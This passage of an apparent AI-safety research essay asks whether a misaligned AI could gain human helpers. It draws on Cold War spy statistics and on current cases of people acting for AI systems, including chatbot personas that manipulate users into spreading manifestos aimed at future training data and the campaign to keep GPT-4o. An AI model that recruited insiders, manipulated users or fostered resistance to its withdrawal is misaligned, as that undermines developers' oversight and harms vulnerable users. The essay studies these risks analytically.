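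Serov was much more patient with a man he calls D, who worked at an important military establishment in a NATO country. D had gambling debts and openly disliked the Soviets. He missed appointments, sometimes turned up drunk, and once stormed out of a meeting. But he brought Top Secret documents. Serov thought D was dangerous to work with, but that the documents justified some risk.

These cases show that a service will put up with a great deal from a person with access but very little from one without it. They do not show that services ignore volunteers. D was a volunteer too, and Serov wanted his officers to take walk-ins more seriously and said that working with them could be very fruitful.

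An intelligence service can sometimes move a willing person into a useful post, but this depends on the person and the employer. In 1956, a man Serov calls Tom wrote to a Soviet embassy. He had recently left a government agency, where he had studied the foreign press. The GRU officer who met him suggested he take a job at a defence establishment and supply information from there. Tom met the officer once more, missed the next meeting, and then said he wanted nothing further to do with the Soviets. He had been willing to pass on what he already knew, but evidently not to start a new career as a spy.

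American intelligence officers changed how they recruited agents as the help they needed changed. Burkett writes that during the Second World War, OSS officers mainly appealed to the patriotism of people under occupation and had no overall strategy for finding the right ones beyond joining up with local activists. In the Cold War, officers turned to officials with access to the secrets of communist governments. This fits the view that volunteers rarely have access. A resistance movement has work for many sorts of people, so it can start with whoever is willing, but someone who wants the minutes of a closed meeting needs a person who was in the room.

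Harrison found the same pattern in the KGB's domestic work. He studied 21 reports on informers in Soviet Lithuania, nearly all from the early 1960s. He writes that the KGB sometimes recruited informers as opportunities arose, but more often identified what it was missing and looked for someone suitable. In 1961 it had about 5,400 informers in Lithuania, which had 2.7 million people. It concentrated them where it expected foreign influence to be strongest, among the young, the educated, and people in fields such as science and culture.

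The access the KGB wanted often depended on whom a person knew. Two-thirds of the 21 had something in their past that counted against them, such as fighting Soviet rule or having the wrong family, and this made them useful because people with similar pasts would talk to them. In one case, the KGB wanted to know about a group of young people whose families had returned from South America and who were desperate to leave again. It first tried to place a willing outsider in the group, but the young people did not trust him and rebuffed him. It then picked out two members and worked on them through their fathers, and both became informers.

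One informer, code-named Ruta, volunteered, which Harrison says was rare. The KGB was delighted to have him. He had spent five years in labour camps for resisting Soviet rule, so Lithuanian nationalists still thought he was one of them, and this access made his offer valuable. But he was soon missing meetings and failing assignments. Such unreliability was common. Nineteen of the 21 informers had agreed to help without an explicit threat, yet only 61 per cent of those whose early work is known cooperated fully at first.

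Harrison's evidence has serious limits as a guide to what an AI would do. The KGB collected these reports to teach good practice, so all of them describe successes. It was also working in its own country, where people knew what it could do to them if they refused, and a misaligned AI would have no such power. Volunteers may also have been less rare than they seem, because a service that distrusts them will end up with few, and Harrison notes that East Germany's secret police had a "pathological fear" of them.

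An AI that could talk to all 10,000 volunteers itself might not need to be as selective as a service with few officers. But if the expected number of post-holders among them is 0.005, the AI will most likely find none, however fast it searches.

### Finding the one or two people who matter

johnswentworth (2022) makes a similar argument about AI risk in a comment on *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He argues that a very capable AI could mostly ignore what ordinary people did about it. He imagines himself in a dispute over government policy with a few dozen much less capable people, who at best organise a small protest. He learns how the relevant office works, reads the laws, identifies the "one or two people" he needs to convince, and goes to meet them. The protest makes no difference to him because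 those officials are ignoring it too.

johnswentworth was talking about opponents. Another commenter, Buck, had argued that an AI trying to take power would have to think about what humans might notice, and johnswentworth was explaining why it might not need to. But the same reasoning applies to supporters. If two officials make the decision, a crowd without access to them can do little to help the AI or to threaten it. A capable AI would then spend its effort on finding the right people, and the number of others who had offered to help would matter little.

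johnswentworth makes fairly clear that this is an intuition about an imagined dispute. It relies on very few people making the decisions, which is often true of a permit or a software change. That is less true of a law, where public support can sway officials, and it would be less true of a company that required several departments to agree to anything important.

It also assumes he could convince the officials once he found them. They might refuse, as the maintainer in the AISI incident did, or report him, though people do not always report such approaches. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment to find out why, in which 300 employees received messages from a recruiter who appeared to have links to a foreign adversary.

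## What intelligence services have got from volunteers

Spy cases offer a partial test of both views, because researchers have compared Americans who volunteered to spy with Americans who were recruited. The volunteers had about as much access as the people foreign intelligence services picked out, and there were nearly three times as many of them, but they failed far more often.

### Volunteers and recruits compared

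*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 Americans who spied or tried to. Herbig and Wiskoff did the work for a research centre that the US Defense Department had founded after a run of damaging spy cases in the 1980s. They built their database from newspapers, biographies and other open sources, and included people who had died, defected or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge if there was clear evidence of spying. The database therefore leaves out people who appear only in the government's classified files, and presumably some spies who were never detected.

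A spy counts as intercepted if the authorities caught him before he passed any information. Anyone who passed something at least once counts as "successful", whatever it was worth.

| | Volunteers | Recruits of family or friends | Recruits of a foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 94 | 22 | 32 |
| Intercepted | 38% | 9% | 3% |
| Top Secret clearance or higher | 47% | 65% | 48% |
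| Median age when spying began | 30 | 26 | 38 |

The table leaves out two people because it is unclear how they started.

Volunteers and the people recruited by intelligence services had almost the same level of clearance. This suggests that volunteers who get as far as offering real secrets are about as well placed as the people a service would have chosen. Volunteers in general may still rarely have access, because the database leaves out most of those with nothing to sell.

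A clearance is only a rough guide to access, though. *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019) describes Elyesa Bazna, valet to the British ambassador in Turkey during the Second World War. The ambassador was sure that Bazna was too stupid to be a spy. Within days of starting work, Bazna knew where the ambassador kept his classified papers. From October 1943 to March 1944 he photographed thousands of documents, which he sold to the Germans.

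The percentages also don't show how much the volunteers delivered. About 58 of the 94 passed information, compared with 31 service recruits and 20 recruits of family or friends. If foreign services had refused every volunteer, they would have lost more than half of these sources. Herbig and Wiskoff's list of the spies whom the public regards as the most damaging includes both volunteers and recruits. Walker, Ames and Hanssen volunteered, but Chinese communists recruited Larry Wu-tai Chin, who spied from inside the CIA, and a friend recruited Clyde Conrad, an army sergeant who sold NATO war plans to Hungary.

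Recruiters seem to have looked for kinds of people whom volunteering did not supply. The largest group of volunteers (40 per cent) worked in communications or intelligence, while the largest group of those recruited by a service (42 per cent) worked in scientific or professional jobs. Foreign services may have especially wanted what scientists knew, or scientists may have been easier to meet and assess. If the first explanation is right, the Soviet bloc had to go looking for particular kinds of people even though it had plenty of volunteers.

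Volunteers who succeeded also seem to have had better access than those who failed. Nearly all intercepted spies were volunteers, and only 22 per cent of intercepted spies had a Top Secret clearance or higher. Since 47 per cent of all volunteers had one, the figure for successful volunteers must have been around 60 per cent, which is higher than for spies recruited by an intelligence service. This estimate is rough because some clearances are unknown.

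### How the share of volunteers changed

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, enlarged the database to 209 people and divided them by when they began.

| Spying began | Number of people | Volunteers | Intercepted | No security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51% | 9% | 18% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 64% | 39% | 28% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 59% | 28% | 43% |

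The share of spies who volunteered rose in the 1980s and then fell slightly, but the share who were intercepted more than quadrupled. More volunteering cannot explain a jump of that size. Only six people in the earliest group were intercepted, so at most 18 per cent of its 34 volunteers were. In the 1980s, 29 people were intercepted. If about nine in ten of them were volunteers, as in the 2002 study, more than half of that decade's 47 volunteers were intercepted.

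The failure rate among volunteers therefore varies over time. Either the people who volunteered in the 1980s were less skilled, or volunteering had become more dangerous. Part of the jump may also reflect missing early cases. Until the mid-1970s the government often preferred to deal with spies quietly rather than take them to court, so some early failures probably never became public.

The growing share of people without clearances partly reflects a change in which offences the database includes. Nearly everyone in the first two groups, and 78 per cent of the latest group, had committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information, usually classified, to a foreign government. The rest of the latest group had committed offences such as leaking to the press or breaking export laws, some of which need no access to secrets.

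### Why so many volunteers failed

Many of the volunteers who failed were young and had little idea what they were doing. Herbig and Wiskoff found that the median age of those who failed was 24, compared with 35 for those who succeeded. Most intercepted spies were junior servicemen, and about half of them had jobs such as driver, guard or repairman. Michael Tobias, a sailor who had stolen cryptographic code cards, phoned the US Secret Service and tried to sell them back, apparently because he thought from its name that it dealt in secrets.

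Taylor and Snow were amazed at the "abject stupidity" in many of their cases. Robert Haguewood told a stranger in a bar, who was an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell classified information to the Soviets. Another man threw a package of secrets over the wall of the Soviet embassy with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire brigade, which took it away. Successful spies also made mistakes, but usually after they had passed some information.

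The other explanation is that first contact was dangerous even for sensible volunteers. The FBI watched the Soviet embassy and intercepted calls to it, and FBI officers often answered offers by pretending to be Soviet. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence company Northrop with excellent access to documents on stealth technology, tried to sell some of them to pay his debts. The man he dealt with claimed to be from the KGB but worked for the FBI.

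Where the volunteers began spying offers a way to compare the two explanations. Herbig and Wiskoff report that 71 of them began in the United States, which leaves about 23 who began abroad. Only five intercepted spies of any kind began abroad, so at most five of those 23 volunteers were intercepted (about 22 per cent), compared with at least 31 of the 71 who began in the United States (44 per cent).

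The gap is even wider among members of the armed forces, who were mostly young wherever they served, which suggests that volunteers abroad did not do better just because they were older or better informed. At least 22 of the roughly 37 who began in the United States failed, or about 59 per cent, compared with at most five of the roughly 36 who began abroad, or 14 per cent. These figures may exaggerate the effect of location, because they include people who were recruited rather than volunteering, who rarely failed and may have been more common abroad. Still, soldiers abroad are unlikely to have been so much more careful than those at home. It seems more likely that they failed less often because the FBI was not watching the places where they made contact.

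The timing supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court to approve wiretaps in secret. Taylor and Snow report that the court approved an average of 530 surveillance orders a year between 1980 and 1994. In the decade before 1975, attorneys general had approved about 177 a year without warrants. The share of detected spies who were caught on their first attempt at spying rose from 23 per cent before 1978 to 38 per cent afterwards. Wood and Wiskoff (1992) studied 117 people in an earlier report from the same research centre, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*. They thought that inept volunteers and better counterintelligence were equally likely explanations for the 1980s figures.

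Only one of these causes would clearly carry over to people who volunteered to help an AI. Some of them would still tell strangers what they were doing, but they would not have to telephone an embassy to make their offer. If the first contact caused most of the failures, volunteers who could make a private offer to an AI might do much better than volunteer spies did.

However, the offer would not be private if the developer read it, and a volunteer may not know who they are dealing with. The FBI, posing as "Vladimir" in Russia, wrote to Robert Hoffman, a retired US Navy submarine technician, and invited him to share his expertise for good pay. Herbig writes that Hoffman agreed within hours. He then left three batches of secrets in a hollow at the base of a tree in Virginia, where the FBI collected them.

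Even a private exchange can leave a record. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on an American destroyer, began emailing a jihadist website in London in late 2000. Nobody stopped him when he first made contact, but British police later raided the home of the site's founder and found a disk with the classified plan for the voyage of Abujihaad's battle group to the Persian Gulf. The FBI arrested Abujihaad in 2007, and a court later convicted him of disclosing the plan.

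### What recruiters added

Intelligence services assessed recruits before approaching them and usually helped them afterwards. Volunteers lacked both advantages. In 1958 a Soviet talent spotter stopped Nelson Drummond, a US Navy clerk, on a London street as he walked home from work. The spotter already knew a good deal about Drummond, including that he was deep in debt, and offered him £250. When the navy sent Drummond back to the United States, his handler stayed in touch and gave him a miniature camera. Drummond spied for five years. He had much less to work out for himself than Tobias, who did not know whom to telephone.

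Volunteers could get the same help once a service accepted them. The KGB trained Herbert Boeckenhaupt, an air force sergeant, to use special writing paper and to leave material in hidden places. But it could not help volunteers whom the FBI caught while they were trying to make contact. Some of the gap between volunteers and recruits therefore exists because volunteers had to take a serious risk to meet a handler, whereas recruits met theirs before taking any real risk.

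The comparison also makes recruiters look more successful than they were, because it leaves out the people who turned them down. Suppose a service approaches ten people, nine refuse, and the tenth hands over a document. The database will contain one recruit and no failures. But a volunteer whose first attempt goes wrong is quite likely to appear in it. Taylor and Snow make a similar point about the KGB's use of friendship and seduction. Their list has only the people who gave in and got caught, and they suspect that a record of every attempt would be much longer.

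The 3 per cent figure describes only what happened after a person said yes, so it excludes the risk of asking, which would probably be greater for a misaligned AI than for an intelligence service.

Uncaught spies could change the comparison in either direction. If recruits were better at staying hidden, the database would understate how many there were and how well they did. But a volunteer who sold secrets once to a foreign attaché and then stopped would be almost impossible to find, and there could be many such volunteers.

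### Money, resentment and loyalty

Motive made a large difference to whether volunteers succeeded. Herbig and Wiskoff use "divided loyalties" to mean attachment to another country or to a cause such as communism. Eighteen of the 94 volunteers spied for this reason, alone or with other reasons, and only one of them was intercepted. Of the other 76 volunteers, 35 (46 per cent) failed.

Thomas Dolce, a civilian analyst at an army testing ground in Maryland, volunteered at least 40 secret documents to South African attachés between 1979 and 1983. He did it without pay because he supported South Africa and hoped to live there.

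An AI might be unable to pay its helpers, and the record of people like Dolce gives some support to the view that volunteers would be enough. But loyalty may not be why they succeeded. Most spies with divided loyalties were civilians, and civilians of all kinds failed much less often than servicemen. Someone with ties to a country may also know whom to approach there, unlike a sailor who has to look up an embassy's telephone number. Volunteers like Dolce were also rare.

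Resentment was a motive for 37 of the 94 volunteers, or 39 per cent, but for only four of the 32 service recruits. Taylor and Snow's figures imply a much smaller role for resentment, mainly because they cover only cases in which it was the main motive. Resentment did not make people more skilful, though. Of the 42 spies of all kinds who had it as a motive, 12 failed, which is close to the average for the whole database.

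### Access through friends and relatives

People without access to secrets can sometimes get them through someone who has it. About a quarter of the people in the 2002 study had no security clearance when they began, and 13 of them relied on a friend or colleague who did. Andrew Daulton Lee, a drug dealer, got documents from his childhood friend Christopher Boyce, who stole them from a secure vault where he worked at the defence contractor TRW. Lee then flew to Mexico City to sell them to the Soviets. James Harper had no clearance either, but his girlfriend, Ruby Schuler, was secretary to the head of another contractor. She let him into her boss's office at weekends to copy papers from the safe, which he sold to Polish intelligence for at least $250,000.

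In the larger 2017 study, 62 people had no clearance when they began. The most common solution, used by 21 of them, was to work with an accomplice who had access. Another ten relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. Ronald Pelton, a retired analyst from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, did a great deal of damage this way because his memory was excellent. Two lied, including Shaaban Shaaban, who offered Iraqi intelligence the names of American spies in Iraq, which he had no means of getting.

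People recruited by family or friends held high clearances more often than either of the other groups, and 10 of the 13 with Top Secret clearance or higher had been recruited by someone with no access. George Trofimoff, for example, spied for 40 years for a Russian Orthodox archbishop who worked for the KGB and had grown up with him as a stepbrother. Herbig and Wiskoff report that 12 of these 22 recruits were motivated partly by wanting to please the person who asked, compared with only two of the 32 recruited by intelligence services.

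In nine of the 18 cases where the recruiter's own history is known, the recruiter had volunteered. Walker brought in his best friend, brother and son because he was about to retire from the navy and lose his own access. The other three recruits with high clearances were Walker's.

This weakens the argument that volunteers would almost never reach a particular post. Suppose again that 500 people hold the post and that one person in 100,000 would knowingly help a misaligned AI. The chance that at least one of the 500 is willing is about 0.5 per cent. But if each of them has 50 close friends and relatives, and these circles do not overlap, another 25,000 people are close to someone who holds the post. The chance that at least one of those 25,000 is willing is about 22 per cent.

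The friend or relative would still have to persuade the person in the post, and nobody knows how often that works. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the expected number of helpers gained this way would be 0.025, which is five times the number expected from waiting for a post-holder to volunteer, but still low. This route also requires somebody to recruit a particular person, even if the AI does not do it.

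Trying to recruit a colleague seems to have been less risky than one might expect. Conrad approached at least four other soldiers about an illegal scheme to make money, and Camp notes that none of them reported him. One said that he "just figured that Old Clyde had something going". Black-market trading was common in the army in Germany at the time, so Conrad's offer may not have sounded like spying. A request to help an AI escape its developer's control would be harder to mistake for something ordinary.

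### Taking a post in order to spy

A volunteer without access could also apply for a job that provides it. Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few spies had sought a clearance intending to spy. Most decided to spy later, when they needed money, had a grievance or saw an opportunity. They give one exception, Edward Buchanan, who admitted joining the US Air Force to sell secrets. While still in training, he offered secrets to the East Germans and the Soviets, although he had none. Air force investigators caught him before his clearance came through.

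Several of the most successful spies, like Philby and the other Cambridge recruits, got their posts after agreeing to spy. Chin appears to have begun working for the Chinese communists as a student in the 1940s. He joined the CIA in 1952 and spied for 33 years in all.

Cuba used this approach at least twice. In 1984 Marta Rita Velazquez, whom Cuban intelligence had recruited the year before, met Ana Montes at a graduate school in Washington. Velazquez assessed and recruited her, and in 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba for training. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency and became its top analyst on Cuba. She spied until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. Herbig also describes Kendall Myers, whom a Cuban officer told to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. By 1985 Myers was an analyst at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for three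 decades without payment.

All of these long careers began with a recruiter who picked a promising person and was able to wait. Buchanan had only his own plan, which failed almost at once. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman who worked for North Korea, also tried to get a government job and to place young Koreans in posts with access, but the material he sent his handlers was publicly available. On this evidence, taking a post in order to spy can work extremely well, but it has mostly worked for services that chose the person first.

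The evidence is thin, however, and this kind of spy may be the hardest to catch. An ordinary background check looks for debts, crimes and foreign ties, and someone who has planned ahead may have none. Herbig and Wiskoff count at least six Americans who were already spying when they passed a screening and kept their clearances. A colleague reported his suspicions about Montes in 1996, but an interview turned up too little to justify a formal investigation, and she was not arrested for another five years. The databases also leave out some cases by design, as when Taylor and Snow excluded foreigners who came to America to get into a sensitive organisation, unless they became citizens.

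The spy record may be a poor guide here for another reason. Enthusiasm for AI draws people to AI companies, whereas few people joined the US Navy because they admired the Soviet Union. An engineer might join with no thought of helping a misaligned system and decide to help one years later, much as most American spies decided to spy after they were hired. This would require no planning or patient recruiter. Still, vague enthusiasm for AI falls far short of Montes's commitment to Cuba.

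Another case suggests how long a volunteer can take to become useful. Robert Lee Johnson, an army sergeant angry about a missed promotion, crossed into East Berlin in 1953 and offered to defect. The KGB persuaded him to go back to his job and spy instead. For nine years he produced little of great importance. Then in 1962 he started work at a courier centre near Paris, where he could get at sealed pouches on their way to American commands across Europe. His offer had looked fairly worthless in 1953, and it became very valuable only because the KGB kept him on.

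### Saboteurs hired online

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers. Russia has responded partly by hiring strangers over the internet. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports a study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank Globsec. The researchers counted 151 cases of sabotage, arson and similar operations linked to Russia in Europe up to February 2026. They identified 172 people who took part, 95 per cent of whom had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Russia denies the accusations.

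These people are only partly comparable with walk-ins. Some answer what amounts to an open call. Lrytas' *Perspėja* (2026) describes an investigation by the news site Vot Tak into a Telegram network that offered between $1,500 and $3,000 for setting fire to NATO equipment, Ukrainian organisations or critical infrastructure. Others are closer to targets. Jan Pad'ourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, told Sahuquillo that recruiters use Telegram to contact people in personal difficulty, or known criminals, and give them a simple task first.

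Either way, the accounts describe people who took a job they were offered, and some of them did not know who it was for. They do not describe Europeans spontaneously offering to commit arson for Russia. In March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. They filmed the fire, and the video reached Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old whom the Russian paramilitary group Wagner had contacted on Telegram. British investigators concluded that the three had no idea they were working for Russia, so the dispute about willing volunteers does not apply to them.

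The study's figures do not give a success or arrest rate, because the study counted attempts as well as completed attacks and could include only cases that had come to light. The London fire involved at least four people, but the study identified barely more than one person per case. If groups of that size are common, many participants remain unknown, and the people researchers can describe may be the ones who made mistakes.

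The cases show that a state can get simple work done this way, and that one organiser could find quite a few people for it. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that a Cuban-born dance teacher living in Russia recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four European Union countries in 2024. But setting a fire needs little access. Russia has also recruited students to gather information, which needs slightly more, but none of these accounts describes an online hire who could approve a payment or open a safe. Russia did not even trust the people who lit the fire in London enough to tell them who they were working for.

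The pay fits this division of labour. Among the 64 American spies whose payments Herbig and Wiskoff could estimate, the most common range was $10,000 to $100,000, mostly in Cold War dollars, which were worth more than today's. A Telegram recruiter offering $3,000 for arson does not have to pay for access, because many other people could set the fire.

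## Who offers to help AI systems today

Many people now do things for AI systems or on their behalf, but few are known to have access that a misaligned AI could use. Nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Running an errand for an AI agent, grieving for a chatbot and arguing for AI rights are all legal, and none of them amounts to helping a misaligned AI. But these people give the best available idea of who might volunteer to help one, because they already come forward.

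### People who register to work for AI agents

The largest group is people registered for hire on RentAHuman. The site opened in February 2026, and *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports that it had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. If each of the 787,000 profiles RentAHuman advertised by December belongs to a registered worker, about two-thirds of those workers joined in the first two weeks.

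Very few of the workers registered on RentAHuman can have found work there. The site's home page gives no figure for completed tasks, but YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined every listing found in searches on 31 May 2026. Of the 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, 531 were already marked "cancelled", leaving 450 that could have led to paid work. If each had employed one person, fewer than one in a thousand of the workers who registered in February would have had a job. Some listings may have had several places, and the searches probably missed others, but there would have to be many times more jobs for more than a small share of these workers to have found one.

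Most of the customers are people too. Of the 779 listings that offered a real task, 676 were labeled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 display names, and outsiders cannot check the labels. In the El País article *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) called the site's success "symbolic for now". One customer, the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler, paid somebody $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Another listing paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall, with no reason given.

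The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that the site was focusing on tasks anyone can do, though customers also post skilled work such as photography, software testing and security audits. There is no public breakdown of where the registered workers are employed. About a quarter of the 779 listings required a little access, because the worker had to use an outside account, for example by posting from it. But almost everyone has an account of some kind, so this is still an ordinary task.

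Registering shows that a person would accept money from an AI agent for a lawful errand. Some would presumably accept illegal ones too, as the saboteurs Russia hired online did, but the number of profiles doesn't indicate how many.

### AI agents that ask for money

Some AI agents have begun emailing strangers to ask for money. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks. The senders identified themselves as AI agents from a company called iLands. Many offered to write articles for a fee, and one email offered the chance to "name any street on Earth".

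An agent called Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a child, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. It said that every action drained its budget, which made finding work "a survival mechanic".

It is unclear whether anyone has paid one of these agents. Yun wrote in its email that its service had received no orders in 26 days. The appeals are a poor test of public sympathy, because journalists get a lot of junk mail and these looked like more of it. Still, the people who have gone to real trouble for an AI system had usually talked to it at length first.

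### Followers of chatbot personas

In 2025 the AI researcher Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Many belonged to people who said their chatbot had "awakened". *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes how the chatbot would take on a persona, a character with its own name and interests, and the user would begin posting on the persona's behalf. The personas claimed to be self-aware and wrote constantly about spirals, so Lopez called their quasi-religious ideas "spiralism". The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT.

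Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that Lopez counted about 10,000 cases across five online platforms in 2025. That is one case for every 19,000 daily ChatGPT users, based on Lopez's figure of 190 million, or one for every 100,000 AI users if there are a billion. The second rate happens to match the rate of willingness used in the earlier calculation of how many insiders might help, but posting a chatbot's poems is a much milder act than helping a misaligned AI.

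The followers mostly produced and spread text. They shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and saved descriptions of their own persona to restore it later. They also founded forums, published manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, about 30 per cent of the personas tracked by CivAI, a group that teaches the public about AI, went on to organise a project of this kind. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* shares much of its text with Lopez's article, so this figure does not independently confirm Lopez's findings.

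Many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, according to an investigation by The Verge cited in *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026). Some personas also produced plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez found "very silly".

Many of their manifestos were explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models. They could affect those models even if no person read them. Developers train models partly on public web pages, so a person needs no inside access to attempt this. Because ten thousand people can publish far more than one, a crowd of ordinary volunteers might be more useful for this than one well-placed insider. It is unknown whether the manifestos have had any effect, but Lopez took the possibility seriously enough to recommend that developers remove spiralist material from their training data.

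Lopez thought the strongest predictors of becoming a follower were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, an interest in mysticism, and mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury. These were impressions from reading accounts, with no comparison group. Lopez also found many kinds of exceptions, from "old grandmas and teenage boys" to "successful developers", but did not count their occupations. A successful developer might have useful access at work, but nothing in the article suggests that any developer used such access to help a persona.

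Most followers would have serious weaknesses as secret helpers. They announced the relationship in public and posted about it so often that forums shut them down. Many soon stopped, some after catching the chatbot in an obvious lie. The phenomenon cooled noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but it continued because users had moved personas to other companies' models. TechRepublic reports that Lopez produced similar behaviour in a small Google model whose training data predated the craze, so the behaviour does not depend on a model having read about spiralism.

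It is hard to say whether these people were volunteers. Lopez describes the personas persuading users to act for them, which sounds like recruitment, but some users had sought out an awakened AI with a prompt they found online. A commenter on the article suggested that the users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings. Lopez agreed that altruism played a part, but thought the chatbots had also given people an inflated sense of importance. Either way, the chatbots influenced whoever happened to be using them, so an AI that gained helpers this way would get a cross-section of susceptible users, who would not be especially likely to hold useful positions.

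*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) looks at a related group, people whose conversations with chatbots fed false beliefs. One user thought that the chatbot was being "tormented". The chatbot dismissed the evidence against this that the user brought from articles and friends. It also persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others had tried to suppress. Someone who believes this has a strong motive to attempt a rescue. But some of the people in these logs were in distress or at risk of harming themselves, so they needed help themselves and were poorly placed to provide it.

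### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, many users demanded the old one back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) records that they described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end outside developers' access to the model that February, and the campaign, known as #keep4o, intensified again.

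*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the campaign's posts by theme and put 6,262 of them (10.91 per cent) under collective action, which implies a total of about 57,400 posts. The number of people posting was presumably much smaller, since campaigners tend to post more than once. More posts (8,548) described users' own experiences with the model.

Affection was only part of the reason for the campaign. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users had built GPT-4o into their work and saw its removal as a loss of productivity, while others had grown attached to it and felt grief or betrayal. These complaints became a protest largely because OpenAI had taken away users' choice of model. A customer who wants a familiar tool back is not siding with an AI against people. The study also shows that many campaigners used AI at work, but so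 do people in a huge number of jobs.

Even so, the campaign got OpenAI to reverse a decision about a model without help from anyone inside the company. This counts against the claim that a crowd without access hardly matters when one or two people make the decision. A few people at OpenAI presumably did make this one, but they cared what paying customers thought. The reversal was temporary, though, and it kept GPT-4o running as a product under OpenAI's control.

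Similar pressure could be more serious if the model were misaligned, because its developer might need to withdraw it quickly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher who considers such attachment a safety problem for that reason. Lopez also wondered whether it was just luck that GPT-4o had inspired a campaign to save it, but gave no evidence that the model had organised one. The users had their own reasons to protest, and they did so openly and legally.

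### Advocates of AI rights and AI succession

Sympathy for AI systems is far more common than any of this activity. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites old American polling, from 2021 to 2023, in which 20 per cent of people believed AI systems were already sentient and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI.

In the same polling, 69 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7 per cent wanted both rights for sentient AI and a ban on developing it. They may have thought that creating such a being would be cruel, dangerous, or both. Someone with these views might object to mistreating an AI system but still welcome a developer shutting down one that was out of control.

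Writers who think AI should succeed humanity go much further. Nobody seems to have counted them, but the best-known, such as Richard Sutton and Larry Page, are far better connected than the average chatbot user. As far as is known, they have only talked and written. Their views are public, so a company worried about such views could easily learn who holds them. An engineer at an AI company who read their work and quietly agreed would be harder to notice, but there is no estimate of how many such engineers exist.

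### Staff of AI companies

At least one insider has already got into trouble for taking an AI system's side. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) calls this one of the first notable cases of an expert making such a claim, and notes that most of the field dismissed it. Lemoine published his conversations with the model, and Google fired him, saying that he had broken its data security policies.

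Lemoine had both sympathy for LaMDA and access to it, and according to Google he broke rules. But he tried to help LaMDA by going public, and as a result he lost his job and his access. He is also only one case, and a volunteer who wanted to stay useful would have behaved quite differently.

More recent reports concern opinions rather than actions. Mills (2026), in the Axios news article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills does not estimate how many employees hold this view. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told her that it was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles,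 but added that people do not always think it is good.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control of AI. Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in a February interview that people would want to turn some "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Elsewhere he had said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

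Amodei rejected the article the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting a system complete a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, although Castro says he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight.

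Amodei was speaking for himself, so his denial does not settle what his employees think. But even if Mills is right about them, that does not mean they would be ready to help a misaligned AI, since they reportedly want a safe handover and a misaligned system would not be safe. The more likely danger is that someone who expects to hand over power eventually would decide too quickly that a particular system deserved it. That person could make this mistake without breaking any rules, perhaps with the approval of colleagues.

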